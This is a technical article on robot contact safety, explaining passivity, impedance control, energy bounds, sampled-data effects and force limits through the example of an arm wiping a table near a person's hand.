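# Passivity, energy tanks and force limits for robots that must touch people and objects

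## Why manipulation needs limits on contact instead of avoidance

Robotic manipulation is the use of machine arms and hands to move, clean, shape or join objects. Factories long kept people safe by putting the arm inside a cage. Collaborative robots, which are lighter arms that share a workspace with people, do without the cage, but Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) observe in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that much research and industrial practice still relies on keeping robots and people apart. Separation works when a robot carries a box past someone, but not when it wipes a surface or seats a plug, because those tasks require the arm to press on things.

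*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a contact-rich task as one that requires sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. This excludes obstacle avoidance, which needs no contact, and simple pick-and-place, where the contact stays fixed once the gripper has closed. Because contact-rich tasks require contact, engineers limit its effects instead of preventing it. Some methods track energy so that the robot never gives out more than it has stored and received. Others cap force, pressure, power or speed, often at values that come from tests of human pain.

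The example used throughout is an arm that wipes a table with a cloth. At the cloth, in the direction of motion, the arm behaves like a 3 kg mass. This is its reflected mass, which varies with posture and direction. A person sitting at the table may have a hand resting on it, so the arm must press on the table without pressing hard on the hand. This hazard is ordinary in workshops. For example, *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes a robot that may clamp the operator's hand as it descends towards a table.

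### A safe set that leaves out the task

Avoidance software usually starts from a function h(q), which is the distance between the robot in posture q and the nearest obstacle, minus a margin. Postures with h(q) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and the software corrects any command that would take the arm out of it. If the table counts as an obstacle and the margin is 1 cm, the robot can't wipe a stain off the table, because every posture in which its cloth touches the stain is outside the safe set.

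Setting the distance margin to zero does not help much, because an arm touching a rigid tabletop is at zero distance whether it presses with 1 N or 100 N. A limit on distance therefore cannot distinguish a gentle wipe from a crushing one.

Designers therefore remove the table from the list of obstacles. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a distance-based filter after a vision-language-action model, a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into motions. They warn that a naive filter treats the objects the task needs as obstacles and blocks the task, so they use a second model to pick out the one object most likely to be in the way. In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) protect the whole arm and whatever it has grasped, but remove the target, the goal and the supporting surface from the obstacle set. Their filter reached 97.38% on a measure of scene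 safety in simulation, but that measure covers only objects outside the task and doesn't show how hard the arm pressed on the objects the task involved.

Other work makes the same distinction between permitted and forbidden contact. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) has a protective mode that rules out all contact and an "engage" mode in which the tool may touch things. The benchmark *SafeManip* (2026) sorts every contact in a simulated kitchen or workshop task into allowed and forbidden classes but sets no force threshold for either class. Such sorting can also misclassify contact. *Synergizing Efficiency and Reliability for Continuous Mobile Manipulation* (2026) points out that once the software treats a carried object as part of the arm, it registers setting the object down as a collision with the surface below.

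Nothing therefore limits the wiping arm's contact with the table, or with anything the robot mistakes for the table. Zhen and colleagues reconstruct the scene from camera images at the start of each episode, so a hand detected then would count as an obstacle, but one that slid under the cloth a minute later probably would not.

*Compliant Explicit Reference Governor for Contact Friendly Robotic Manipulators* (Gautam, Briscoe-Martinez et al., 2025) replaces the distance rule with one that requires the arm either to stay clear of the surface or to touch it with no more than a set amount of energy. If the surface remains a hard limit, the software brings the arm to a full stop. The new rule lets the arm wipe the surface, and the difficulty is then choosing the right quantity to limit.

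### The arm as a spring

To see where contact force comes from, take the equation of motion of an arm:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + J(q)ᵀF_ext

q is the list of joint angles, and q̇ and q̈ are their velocities and accelerations. M(q) is the mass matrix, which describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in a given posture. C(q, q̇)q̇ gives the Coriolis and centrifugal torques that arise when several joints turn at once, and g(q) is the torque due to gravity. On the right, τ is the torque from the motors and F_ext is the force that the surroundings exert on the end effector, the tool or gripper at the arm's tip. J(q) is the Jacobian, the matrix that converts joint velocities into the velocity of the end effector. Its transpose converts a force at the end effector into torques at the joints.

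Most contact tasks use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring and damper attached to a moving target:

F = K(x_d − x) − D·v

F is the force the controller commands at the end effector, x is the end effector's position, v is its velocity and x_d is the target position. K is the stiffness, in newtons per metre, and D is the damping, in newton-seconds per metre. The motors supply the torque τ = J(q)ᵀF plus the torque needed to cancel gravity.

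In free air, the arm moves until x reaches x_d and the spring force falls to zero. If the target is below a tabletop, the table stops the arm before it gets there. With K = 1,000 N/m and a target 2 cm below the surface, the cloth comes to rest on the table, v is zero, and the arm presses with 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 N, roughly the weight of a 2 kg bag of flour. Gautam and colleagues divide the force they want by the stiffness to find how far below the surface the target may go.

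In contact work, a policy normally applies force by commanding a target position inside a solid object. Zhang and colleagues conclude that position alone cannot determine whether a command is safe. A target 2 cm below the surface produces 6 N at a stiffness of 300 N/m and 200 N at 10,000 N/m.

### Which quantity tracks which harm

Five mechanical quantities recur in the methods. A force and a torque at one point, taken together, make up a wrench.

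| Quantity | What it is | In the wiping example | Harm it tracks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force (N) | How hard the arm pushes | 20 N of steady pressing | Squeezing |
| Torque (N·m) | Turning effect: force times lever arm | 20 N acting 0.5 m from a joint gives 10 N·m | Twisting |
| Pressure (N/cm²) | Force divided by contact area | 20 N under a 20 cm² pad gives 1 N/cm² | Puncture and cuts |
| Energy (J) | Work the arm can do, including ½mv² from its motion | 3 kg at 0.25 m/s carries about 0.09 J | Impact |
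| Power (W) | Force times velocity: energy per second | 20 N while pushing something along at 0.1 m/s gives 2 W | Sudden surges and growing oscillation |

None of these measures can replace all the others. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle exerts more than 1,000 N/cm² and causes sharp pain, while the ball exerts under 50 N/cm² and causes little or none. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites laboratory tests in which sharp or edged contacts damaged skin at levels that the ISO robot standard permits. A limit on power alone would not stop a robot from pressing on a still hand with a steady 20 N, because a hand that doesn't move receives no power.

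Whether a robot finishes its task doesn't reliably indicate any of these quantities. Gautam and colleagues had a real arm sweep an eraser across a whiteboard under three controllers. All three cleaned it, but only their own kept the arm's energy during contact below each of the three caps they tried. The difference affected the outcome when the arm had to push a tower of wooden blocks without toppling it. Their controller succeeded, but the version without an energy limit knocked the tower over, as did an ordinary impedance controller with its slower tuning. With its faster tuning, the impedance controller exceeded the arm's joint-speed limits when it started from far away.

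### Where the filter sits

In a typical system, a slow layer called the policy chooses what to do and issues commands roughly 10 to 100 times a second, while a fast layer called the controller drives the motors. *CRISP* (San José Pro, Hausdörfer and colleagues, 2025) ran one learned policy at about 10 Hz and another at about 30 Hz over a controller that computed joint torques at 1,000 Hz. In most learning-based systems the policy outputs a target position, but some policies output more than that. The policy in *Compliance for Free* (2026), for example, sends both a target and a stiffness about ten times a second.

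A safety filter goes between the two layers, or inside the fast one. It passes a command through unchanged unless the command would break a stated limit, in which case it changes the command as little as possible. Depending on the design, it may shift the target, lower the stiffness or cut the torque.

The difference in speed between the layers is a reason to run the filter in the faster one. At 0.25 m/s, a target moves 2.5 cm between commands sent at 10 Hz. If a hand stops the cloth just after a command is sent, the target keeps moving, and with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m the contact force reaches 25 N before the policy can react. A 1,000 Hz loop can react after the target has moved only 0.25 mm.

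The simplest useful filter is a limit on the distance between target and arm. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained policies by trial and error on a real arm, with commands at 10 Hz and an impedance loop at 1,000 Hz, and clipped this distance to a small value Δ inside the fast loop. With a spring stiffness of 1,000 N/m and Δ = 5 mm, the steady pressing force cannot exceed 5 N, however deep the policy puts its target. The limit hardly slows free motion, because the clipped target can move ahead 5 mm at each of the 100 fast steps within one policy step. Luo and colleagues rejected two alternatives. Lower stiffness makes the arm inaccurate, and clipping the policy's own output forces the arm to move in tiny steps, which makes learning very slow.

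Their bound on the total force is K·Δ + 2D·Δ·f, where f is the frequency of the fast loop. The second term covers the worst case, in which the stretch swings from one extreme to the other within a single step. With a damping of 100 N·s/m, a plausible value for this arm, that term is 1,000 N, so on paper the clip limits little besides steady pressing. The clip also doesn't limit the momentum of the 3 kg that arrives with the cloth. If removing the stain takes 10 N, Δ has to be 1 cm, and the robot can then also press with 10 N on a hand that gets in the way.

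### What a policy gets wrong in contact

*Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) examines failures of vision-language-action models in almost 2,500 trials on a real arm. Many were errors of position. In one, the arm held a USB plug less than a millimetre out of line and kept pushing while force built up against the rim of the socket. In another, it missed the hard stop at the end of a lock and kept pushing the key. Contact makes such errors more likely because the tool hides the critical spot from the camera just when the necessary corrections become very small. The unmodified model seated the key in 15% of its trials. A version with better training and a force signal reached 60%, but still often pushed the key too far or not far enough.

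Erasing a whiteboard went much better, with success rates between 77.5% and 100% for all the models Parés-Morlans and colleagues compared. They credit the compliant controller, which kept the eraser against the board without the policy having to reason about force. This is encouraging for the wiping arm, but a trial counted as a success if the arm finished within a minute, and no trial included a person's hand on the board.

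A policy that also sets the stiffness K can get the stiffness wrong as well as the position. Doubling K doubles the force produced by the same position error.

Bad timing can cause failure even when each command is sensible on its own, because commands can quickly become outdated once parts are touching. *Wrench-ACT* (2026) reports a policy that commands forces and torques directly and inserts an industrial connector in 80% of trials when run at 50 Hz. When the policy was slowed to 30 Hz and the steps in between were executed blindly, success fell to 36%, and at 15 Hz it fell to 20%. These results come from a single delicate task, with only 25 trials at each reduced rate, and they measure success rather than force.

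The worst error for the person at the table is misjudging what the arm is touching. Suppose the policy has learned to aim 2 cm below the tabletop, and the cloth slides onto a hand 2.5 cm thick. The target is now 4.5 cm below the point of contact. If the hand hardly compresses, the force rises from 20 N to nearly 45 N with no change in the policy's command, and the hand is trapped against the table.

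### Stable contact and harmless contact

Methods for limiting contact address two questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to both. The first is whether contact stays stable, so that the cloth settles on the surface instead of bouncing off and coming back harder each time because the controller adds energy with every bounce. The usual tool for ensuring this is passivity, which means that a system never gives out more energy than it has stored and received. *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) recalls a theorem that for any robot that is not passive, some passive surroundings exist that will make the combined system unstable.

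The other question is whether contact stays harmless, which depends on the robot and also on which part of the body it touches, over what area, and whether that part can move away. Zanella and colleagues call equating passivity with safety a frequent misconception. A passive robot can store a lot of energy and release it suddenly, and it can also do harm while hardly moving. For example, an arm with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m and a fixed target 2 cm inside someone's hand acts as a spring and a damper, so it is passive, but it will press steadily with up to 200 N for as long as the power stays on. Conversely, an unstable robot may be harmless, such as a very light gripper that chatters against a tabletop at 2 N.

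## Passivity and stable contact with unknown surroundings

The wiping arm will touch a table, a cup, a bunched-up cloth and perhaps a hand, and nobody can write down in advance how all of them will respond. Passivity lets a designer prove that contact stays stable without that knowledge. The definition concerns a power port, a pair of variables whose product is power, such as the force on the cloth and the cloth's velocity. Call the port's input u and its output y. A system is passive if it has a storage function V, which depends on the system's state and is never negative, such that

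V(t) − V(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ yᵀu ds

for every possible input and every later time t. The integral is the energy that has come in through the port, and the left-hand side is the rise in stored energy. The system may lose energy as heat, but it can't create any.

Because V never falls below zero, the surroundings can draw out at most V(0) plus whatever energy they put in. Suppose the cloth moves at 0.25 m/s while the controller's 1,000 N/m spring is stretched by 2 cm. The 3 kg arm then has 0.09 J of kinetic energy, and the spring stores 0.2 J. If the arm is passive, it can deliver no more than 0.29 J to whatever it hits.

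### Proof for the arm and its controller

To apply the definition to an arm, add joint friction to its equation of motion:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + R(q)q̇ + g(q) = τ + J(q)ᵀF_ext

R(q) is a matrix of friction coefficients, and q̇ᵀRq̇ ≥ 0 because friction always opposes motion. The arm's mechanical energy is E = ½q̇ᵀMq̇ + U(q), where U is the potential energy due to gravity and g is its gradient. Its rate of change is

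dE/dt = q̇ᵀMq̈ + ½q̇ᵀṀq̇ + q̇ᵀg

Now substitute for Mq̈ from the equation of motion. The gravity terms cancel. The terms in Ṁ and C also cancel, because Coriolis and centrifugal torques redirect motion without doing net work. Since Jq̇ is the end effector's velocity v, this leaves

dE/dt = q̇ᵀτ + vᵀF_ext − q̇ᵀRq̇ ≤ q̇ᵀτ + vᵀF_ext

Integrating over time gives the passivity inequality. Its storage function is E, shifted by a constant so that its lowest value is zero. The arm has two power ports, one at the motors and one at the point of contact. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) treat the energy lost to friction as a passivity margin, so the inequality holds by a wider margin when friction removes more energy.

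An arm without a controller is therefore always passive, and only the torques from its motors can change that. Under impedance control with constant stiffness, the motors supply τ = Jᵀ[K(x_d − x) − Dv] + g(q). The controller's spring exists only in software, but the proof counts its energy as if it were made of steel:

V = ½q̇ᵀMq̇ + ½(x_d − x)ᵀK(x_d − x)

Gravity has dropped out because the motors cancel it. Differentiating as before, and writing v_d for the velocity of the target, gives

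dV/dt = vᵀF_ext − vᵀDv − q̇ᵀRq̇ + v_dᵀK(x_d − x)

If the target stays still, the last term is zero. The two damping terms can only remove energy, so dV/dt ≤ vᵀF_ext and the controlled arm is passive at the point of contact.

The fixed target is essential because a moving target acts as a second input, through which energy enters the spring and then the robot (Folkertsma and Stramigioli, 2017, *Energy in Robotics*). A policy that moves the target at 0.1 m/s against a spring force of 20 N supplies 2 W. Raising the stiffness while the spring is stretched also adds energy.

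Many papers on the subject write such systems in port-Hamiltonian form, which makes passivity visible at a glance. With z for the state and H(z) for the total energy, the equations are

ż = [S(z) − R(z)]∇H + G(z)u,  y = G(z)ᵀ∇H

S is skew-symmetric (Sᵀ = −S) and moves energy around inside the system without loss. R is positive semidefinite and describes friction, while G describes the port. The energy then changes at the rate dH/dt = yᵀu − ∇HᵀR∇H, which is at most yᵀu. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, stress that joining such systems at their ports yields another system of the same form. A designer can therefore treat the controller as one more physical component.

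### Joining two passive systems

Let the arm press on an object. At the point of contact both have the same velocity v, and if the object pushes on the arm with F_ext, the arm pushes back with −F_ext. When both are passive,

dV_arm/dt ≤ vᵀF_ext

dV_object/dt ≤ −vᵀF_ext

The arm gains the power that the object gives up, so the sum of their stored energies cannot rise. If a person also pushes on the pair, the sum can rise by at most the energy that the push supplies. The pair is therefore passive, with storage function V_arm + V_object, and a third passive object can be added in the same way. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, also prove that if outside forces can act on both parts, the combination is passive only when each part is.

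Passivity alone does not guarantee stability. A frictionless puck is passive, but after a single tap it slides away and never returns. For stability, the total stored energy must have a strict minimum at the resting state. The energy cannot rise, so an arm that starts close to that state stays close to it. To settle there, the arm also needs damping that drains energy from every motion.

In his MIT lecture notes *Interaction Stability*, Hogan works through this proof for an impedance-controlled arm with a fixed target. The proof requires that the object be passive and stable by itself and that the contact generate no power. The arm must also have no spare joints and avoid singular postures, in which it cannot move in some direction. A seven-joint arm has a spare joint, so its elbow may drift while the spring holds the cloth in place.

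The controller can remain passive even if its model of the arm's geometry is badly wrong, provided the model is self-consistent. The same reasoning applies to contact at an unexpected place, such as a person leaning on the arm's forearm instead of its tool.

The result is weaker for sliding contact because, as Hogan and Buerger (2005) warn in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, sliding friction may leave the arm unable to settle at the intended resting state, although the total energy stays bounded. Only the energy bound applies to wiping with a cloth, since the cloth slides constantly.

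### Hogan's case for impedance control

Neville Hogan of MIT introduced impedance control in 1985, in response to designs that controlled either position or force. He argued that a manipulator exchanges mechanical work with whatever it touches, so a designer can't treat it as an isolated machine. Position and force at the contact depend on both the robot and the object, so no controller can exert 20 N on empty air or move a tool to a point behind a rigid wall. The robot's relation between motion and force at the contact, called impedance, depends only on the robot and can stay the same whatever it touches.

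The choice of impedance also assumes that most objects in the surroundings are masses or fixed surfaces. A mass responds to force with motion, and a rigid surface doesn't move however hard the robot pushes. Hogan concluded that the robot should do the opposite and respond to motion with force, as a spring does.

He also assumed that a robot could produce any impedance its designer wanted. Hogan and Buerger concede that this is hard in practice, because heavy links and geared motors make most arms behave like masses. That favours admittance control, in which the robot measures force and responds with motion.

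Stability is another reason to consider both sides of the contact. Hogan and Buerger analyse a mass m with friction b under a proportional-integral controller, which adds up the position error over time to remove it. With proportional gain K_P, the robot alone is stable if the integral gain K_I is below bK_P/m. Once it grips an object of mass m_e, the limit falls to bK_P/(m + m_e).

If the 3 kg arm has a friction of 30 N·s/m and a proportional gain of 1,000 N/m, it is stable without a load at any integral gain below 10,000 N/(m·s). At an integral gain of 8,000 N/(m·s), it works well until it picks up something heavier than 0.75 kg, which makes it oscillate with growing amplitude.

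A stiff object can have the same effect on a robot that uses a force sensor. In another of Hogan and Buerger's examples, a flexible link joins two 10 kg masses, with the motor at one end and the force sensor at the other. The robot is stable in free space. When it touches a spring as stiff as its link, it oscillates a little less than once a second, and the oscillation grows more than sevenfold every second.

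### What an arm needs in order to be stable against any passive object

Colgate and Hogan showed in 1988 that, for linear systems, an arm remains stable against every passive object if and only if the arm is itself passive at the point of contact.

Hogan and Buerger explain the proof in terms of phase, the shift in timing between two oscillations. When an oscillating force shakes a passive object, the object's velocity can lead or lag the force by at most 90°, because with a larger shift the object would supply power on average. An arm and an object in contact form a feedback loop, since motion produces force through the arm and force produces motion through the object. Such a loop becomes unstable only if its phase passes 180° while its gain is high enough, according to the Nyquist criterion, a standard test for feedback loops. If the arm and object are both passive, their phase shifts add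 up to at most 180°, so they never destabilise each other, however stiff or heavy they are.

The same argument works in reverse. If the arm's phase shift exceeds 90° at some frequency, either an ideal spring or an ideal mass will push the total past 180°, because they add 90° in opposite directions. With the right stiffness or mass, the gain at that frequency is high enough for instability. This gives a practical test for passivity, because an arm that no spring or mass can destabilise is passive.

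Fasse and Hogan describe in *Control of Physical Contact and Dynamic Interaction* how Colgate tested the prediction on a real two-link arm. He designed a tracking controller with no force sensor, using a standard method that ignored passivity. Measurements confirmed that the controlled arm was not passive. It followed its path accurately in free space but became unstable when it touched a stiff enough spring or a heavy enough mass. The experiment shows that contact can destabilize a robot even without force feedback or a rigid surface.

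Colgate and Hogan's proof assumes that the arm and the object behave linearly, but a real arm does so only approximately, near one posture and one contact force. Stramigioli (2015), in *Energy-Aware Robotics*, extended the converse to nonlinear systems, giving the general theorem on non-passive robots mentioned earlier. Folkertsma and Stramigioli repeat the proof, which constructs a passive environment that destabilises the robot. If the robot is not passive, some input ū(t) draws unlimited energy from it. The proof attaches a lossless energy store to the robot through a gearbox whose ratio varies over time to deliver exactly that input. The store starts with enough energy to cover any period in which ū(t) puts energy into the robot. It never creates energy, so it is passive, but the energy it collects from the robot grows without limit.

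Such a device is peculiar, and Folkertsma and Stramigioli acknowledge that a robot might never meet one. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, also describe the 2015 result more cautiously. In their account, for any given amount of energy, some passive system will extract more than that from the robot, which demonstrates "some sort of instability".

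Their own theorem is more precise but covers fewer robots. It applies to a robot whose behaviour is the sum of a linear part that does not change over time and a passive linear part that may. The environment can be nonlinear. The robot must be output strictly passive if one fixed bound is to limit how much the robot and environment together amplify outside forces, for every passive environment. At the point of contact, this means it must dissipate energy at an average rate of at least some positive constant times the square of its velocity.

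Khong and van der Schaft illustrate this with a mass that has damping d and touches a spring. If the spring loses no energy, the mass settles only if d is positive. If the spring has some damping of its own, the mass can settle even when d is slightly negative, so a robot can pass a test on a soft, lossy object and still fail to settle against a good steel spring. They left open a full state-space version of the theorem, which would cover nonlinear robots more generally.

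### How digital control creates energy

The proof for the impedance controller assumed that the spring force follows the position at every instant. A digital controller reads the position once every T seconds and holds the force constant until the next reading, so the force is always slightly out of date.

When a hand pushes the arm a distance d against its spring at a steady speed s, the force lags behind the growing stretch and is too low by KsT/2 on average. When the arm moves back at the same speed, the force lags behind the shrinking stretch and is too high by the same amount. The hand therefore gets back KsTd more energy than it put in. With K = 5,000 N/m, a speed of 0.1 m/s and a distance of 1 cm, the spring holds at most 0.25 J, and the hand gains 0.1 J per cycle at an update rate of 50 Hz or 0.005 J at 1,000 Hz.

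Real friction can absorb this energy. Damping of b in the mechanism removes bsd on each leg of the trip, or 2bsd in all, which covers the gain if b is at least KT/2. In the 1990s Colgate and Schenkel derived the full condition for a virtual wall, a spring and damper that a computer simulates so that a person holding a motorised handle feels a solid surface:

b > KT/2 + |B|

Here b is the physical damping of the device, K the stiffness of the simulated wall, B its simulated damping and T the time between updates. The condition is necessary and sufficient for passivity in their model of a device that moves along one axis. Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024), in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, found that the earlier derivation was not completely rigorous, gave a rigorous proof and derived a simpler expression for the damping such devices need.

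With B = 0, a wall of 5,000 N/m needs 2.5 N·s/m of physical damping at 1,000 Hz and 50 N·s/m at 50 Hz. This is another reason to compute the spring force in the fast control loop. The wiping arm's softer 1,000 N/m spring needs 0.5 N·s/m at 1,000 Hz, but 50 N·s/m if a policy updates the force ten times a second.

Simulated damping makes the condition harder to meet because the controller's velocity estimate, taken from the last two position readings, is late. For a vibration of angular frequency ω, the requirement is b > KT/2 − B cos(ωT). When the motion is slow, the cosine is close to 1 and simulated damping helps. At half the update rate, the cosine is −1 and the damping force arrives so late that it pushes in the direction of motion. Passivity has to hold at every frequency, so this worst case sets the limit.

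As an alternative to physical damping, *A novel theory for sampled data system passivity* proposes a way of connecting the digital and physical sides that preserves passivity at any update rate. Folkertsma and Stramigioli show how a controller can calculate the energy it injects. If a motor's torque stays constant between two readings, the energy it delivers is exactly that torque times the change in joint angle, however far apart the readings are. In their simulation of a motor lifting a 1 kg mass, control deteriorated as the update rate fell from 50 to 5 Hz, but the calculated energy still matched the true energy. The position sensor must be at the motor, and a sensor with coarse steps gives only upper and lower bounds on the energy, which drift apart over time.

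### Is passivity a must?

Researchers who design robots around energy often treat passivity at the point of contact as a requirement, which they call "passivity as must". Califano and colleagues, some of whom helped develop this approach, report that many control engineers don't accept the requirement. They trace it to the rule of thumb that a designer should prove stability without assuming a model of the surroundings. If that rule holds, the converse theorems imply that the robot must be passive. The argument also assumes that the surroundings are passive, which may not be true of people, because their muscles supply energy.

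Critics object that the rule is too strict. Fasse and Hogan observe that "all passive objects" includes infinitely stiff and infinitely heavy ones. A robot in a real workplace meets a narrower range of objects, and a designer who knows the limits of that range can relax the rule. The arm with an integral gain of 8,000 is not passive, but in Hogan and Buerger's simple model it stays stable with any load under 0.75 kg, which may be enough if it only ever holds a cloth.

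Simulated damping is a stronger example. With K = 1,000 N/m, B = 100 N·s/m and a 1,000 Hz loop, Colgate and Schenkel's condition requires more than 100 N·s/m of physical damping, which a low-friction arm is unlikely to have. However, the simulated damping does harm only above 250 Hz. To make a rigid 3 kg arm vibrate that fast, an object would need a stiffness of about 7 million N/m, far more than a hand or a padded surface has. An arm can therefore fail the passivity test because of objects it is unlikely to touch. Real arms flex, though, and their vibrations can make this simple estimate too optimistic.

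Passivity also does not measure how well a robot does its job, as Califano and colleagues point out. They add that ignoring the surroundings is a questionable way to design for a task that depends on them. Hogan and Buerger argue that passivity need not make a robot perform worse, because it restricts only the timing of the response, not its strength. In principle, a passive robot can be as stiff or as soft as its designer likes.

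This reply is correct for linear models but leaves out practical problems. If joint friction resists with 5 N, an arm with a 1,000 N/m spring can stop 5 mm short of its target. The usual fix is integral control, which is not passive. Folkertsma and Stramigioli accept that strict passivity may reduce accuracy or speed too much in high-friction machines.

Some tasks need a steady supply of energy, and Califano and colleagues give walking as an example. A walking robot loses energy at each footfall and must replace that energy to keep walking. A strictly passive controller can deliver only the energy it started with, so the robot must eventually stop.

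Wiping has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the cloth presses on the table with 20 N and the friction coefficient is 0.5, the drag is 10 N. Moving at 0.1 m/s then takes 1 W, or 60 J a minute, whereas a 1,000 N/m spring with its target fixed 10 cm away stores only 5 J. The rest has to come from moving the target, which the proof for a fixed target doesn't cover. *Analyzing physical system interaction*, a 1999 MIT thesis, criticizes the early stability results for assuming that no power enters through commands, which is true of few real systems.

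These objections are convincing for a robot that repeats one task on known parts, because its designer can model and test the contact. They are less convincing for an arm that wipes tables in an office. Its designer can't list what will be on the tables, so a proof of stability that doesn't depend on such a list is worth some loss of accuracy. The arm still needs energy for the task, so the designer has to decide how much to supply and when.

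Califano and colleagues favour a supervising program that gives the robot energy according to its task and keeps it passive when it gives none. *Robust Semi-passive Velocity Field Control with Boundedness Guarantees for Safe Interaction* (2026) instead presents a controller that moves smoothly between passive and non-passive behaviour. The paper proves that the robot's energy and motion converge to bounded regions even when outside forces act on it. So far, the method has been tested only in simulations of a robot arm.

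## Whether people and surroundings can be assumed passive

The stability guarantee applies only when the surroundings are passive, and people may not be, because muscles can keep supplying energy. Designers still usually treat people as passive, and both measurements and theory give some support for doing so.

### The case for a passive arm

In the 1980s, Mussa-Ivaldi, Hogan and Bizzi used a robot to move people's hands a short way in various directions while the people tried to relax, and measured the force with which each hand pulled back. These measurements give a stiffness matrix that relates displacement in two directions to force in two directions. The symmetric part of the matrix behaves like a set of springs, but springs can't produce the antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part has size k_a, moving the hand around a closed loop of area A in the right direction extracts 2k_aA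 of energy from it each time.

Hogan (1989), in *Controlling impedance at the man/machine interface*, reviewed such experiments and concluded that the arm has the impedance of a passive object, even though nerves and muscles actively control it. *Is the Human Operator in a Teleoperation System Passive?*, by Dyck, Jazayeri and Tavakoli, reports that he found the antisymmetric part of the stiffness negligible. In one of their trials with a relaxed arm, it was about 11 N/m, which would yield 7 mJ when the hand moves once around a circle of 1 cm radius. However, the review *Mechanical Impedance and Its Relations to Motor Control, Limb Dynamics* notes that the early measurements used forces from before the onset of voluntary reaction, so they describe how an arm resists a small push but not how the person then reacts.

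To deal with deliberate movement, designers split the person's force into two parts:

f = f*(t) − f_react

f_react is the arm's resistance to motion, and f* is the force the person chooses to apply. If the robot and the resistance are both passive, their combined energy can rise only by the work that f* does. Atashzar, Shahbazi and colleagues (2017), in *A Grasp-based Passivity Signature for Haptics-enabled Human-Robot Interaction*, use this split and require only that f* stay within some bound. A person who pushes the wiping arm with a steady 10 N, against a spring of 1,000 N/m, moves it 1 cm and then does no more work.

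Deliberate movement is also slow. Atashzar and colleagues take 2 Hz as the upper limit for everyday motion, so nobody could deliberately add energy to an instability that shakes the cloth at 20 Hz. Buerger (2005), in *Stable, High-Force, Low-Impedance Robotic Actuators for Human-Interactive Machines*, reports that researchers have long used this argument, or the limited energy that people produce, to explain why passive robots work safely with people. He adds that the argument doesn't strictly fit passivity theory, which makes no exception for slow sources of energy.

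*Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation* (Black and Salcudean, 2025) offers some support for assuming that people are passive when they move on purpose. Twelve subjects used a real handle to follow a virtual tool shown in a headset, at up to about 0.6 Hz. A simple mass-spring-damper model reproduced their motion to within about 6%, and they were passive with a large margin at practical frequencies. However, this margin describes how the person's response relates to the displayed motion, so it need not represent physical energy. The analysis also assumes that the person is willing and able to follow.

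### Reactions that add energy

The split breaks down when the force a person chooses depends on what the robot has just done. Suppose someone pushes a displaced arm back towards its old place with a stiffness k, but only after a delay T. During slow motion, the position a time T ago was roughly x − Tv, so the push is

−k(x − Tv) = −kx + kTv

The first term is an ordinary spring. The second term pushes in the direction of motion, so it acts as negative damping of size kT. A digital controller that responds late adds energy for the same reason. With a stiffness of 200 N/m and a delay of 150 ms, the person contributes −30 N·s/m of damping. Reflexes have the same effect, but their delay is shorter, so they add less energy for the same stiffness.

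Dyck and colleagues looked for such effects in 2013. Their one subject, a 23-year-old man, held the handle of a robot that moved in a horizontal plane. In five trials, he relaxed while the robot displaced his hand by 5 mm. In ten more, he tried to hold his hand still while the robot pushed it with a force of 5 N in five trials and 2 N in the other five. For each trial, they fitted a mass, a damping and a stiffness to the data and checked whether the resulting model of the arm was passive from 0 to 10 Hz.

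The relaxed arm passed every trial, but the resisting arm passed only three of the five trials at 5 N and none at 2 N. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to reaction time. For about 150 ms the subject could not respond, and his arm absorbed energy as the robot pushed it away. He then drove his hand back to the target, which put energy into the robot. A 5 N push moved his hand fast enough for the absorbed energy to exceed the energy he put in during most trials. A 2 N push did not, so a gentle robot can gain more energy from someone who resists it than a forceful robot can.

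The results of individual trials are less certain than the explanation. On the published figures, all seven failures come from an asymmetric inertia matrix, and they begin between about 1 and 8 Hz. A real mass has a symmetric matrix, so the asymmetry must reflect the subject's corrections or an error in the fit. The results for relaxed arms are also uncertain, because Dyck and colleagues left out the antisymmetric stiffness, and this omission favours a finding of passivity. When they kept it wherever it exceeded 5%, roughly the error they saw with real springs, 13 of the 15 trials failed, including at least three with a relaxed arm.

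### Excess and shortage of passivity

Since an arm may be slightly active or strongly passive, it helps to measure the margin. Let the robot have storage function V_r and dissipate at least εv² of power at the contact, where v is the speed. Let the surroundings have storage function V_e and supply at most δv² beyond what they have stored:

dV_r/dt ≤ vᵀF_ext − εv²

dV_e/dt ≤ −vᵀF_ext + δv²

The robot has an excess of passivity ε, and the surroundings have a shortage of passivity δ. Both have the units of damping. Adding the two lines gives

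d(V_r + V_e)/dt ≤ −(ε − δ)v²

If ε is at least δ, the total energy can't rise, even though the surroundings are active. Zanella and colleagues call this robust stability. A person's excess can also make up for a robot's shortage.

In *Stability Analysis of Teleoperation Systems under Strictly Passive and Non-passive Operator*, Jazayeri, Dyck and Tavakoli measured a 29-year-old man's excess and shortage of passivity by adding up force times velocity over time. In five trials with a relaxed arm, he absorbed energy, with an excess of 10.81 ± 0.78. In four trials where he moved the handle to follow a target that jumped 5 mm at a time, he supplied energy, with a shortage of 27.19 ± 3.46. If velocity is the input, these figures are in N·s/m.

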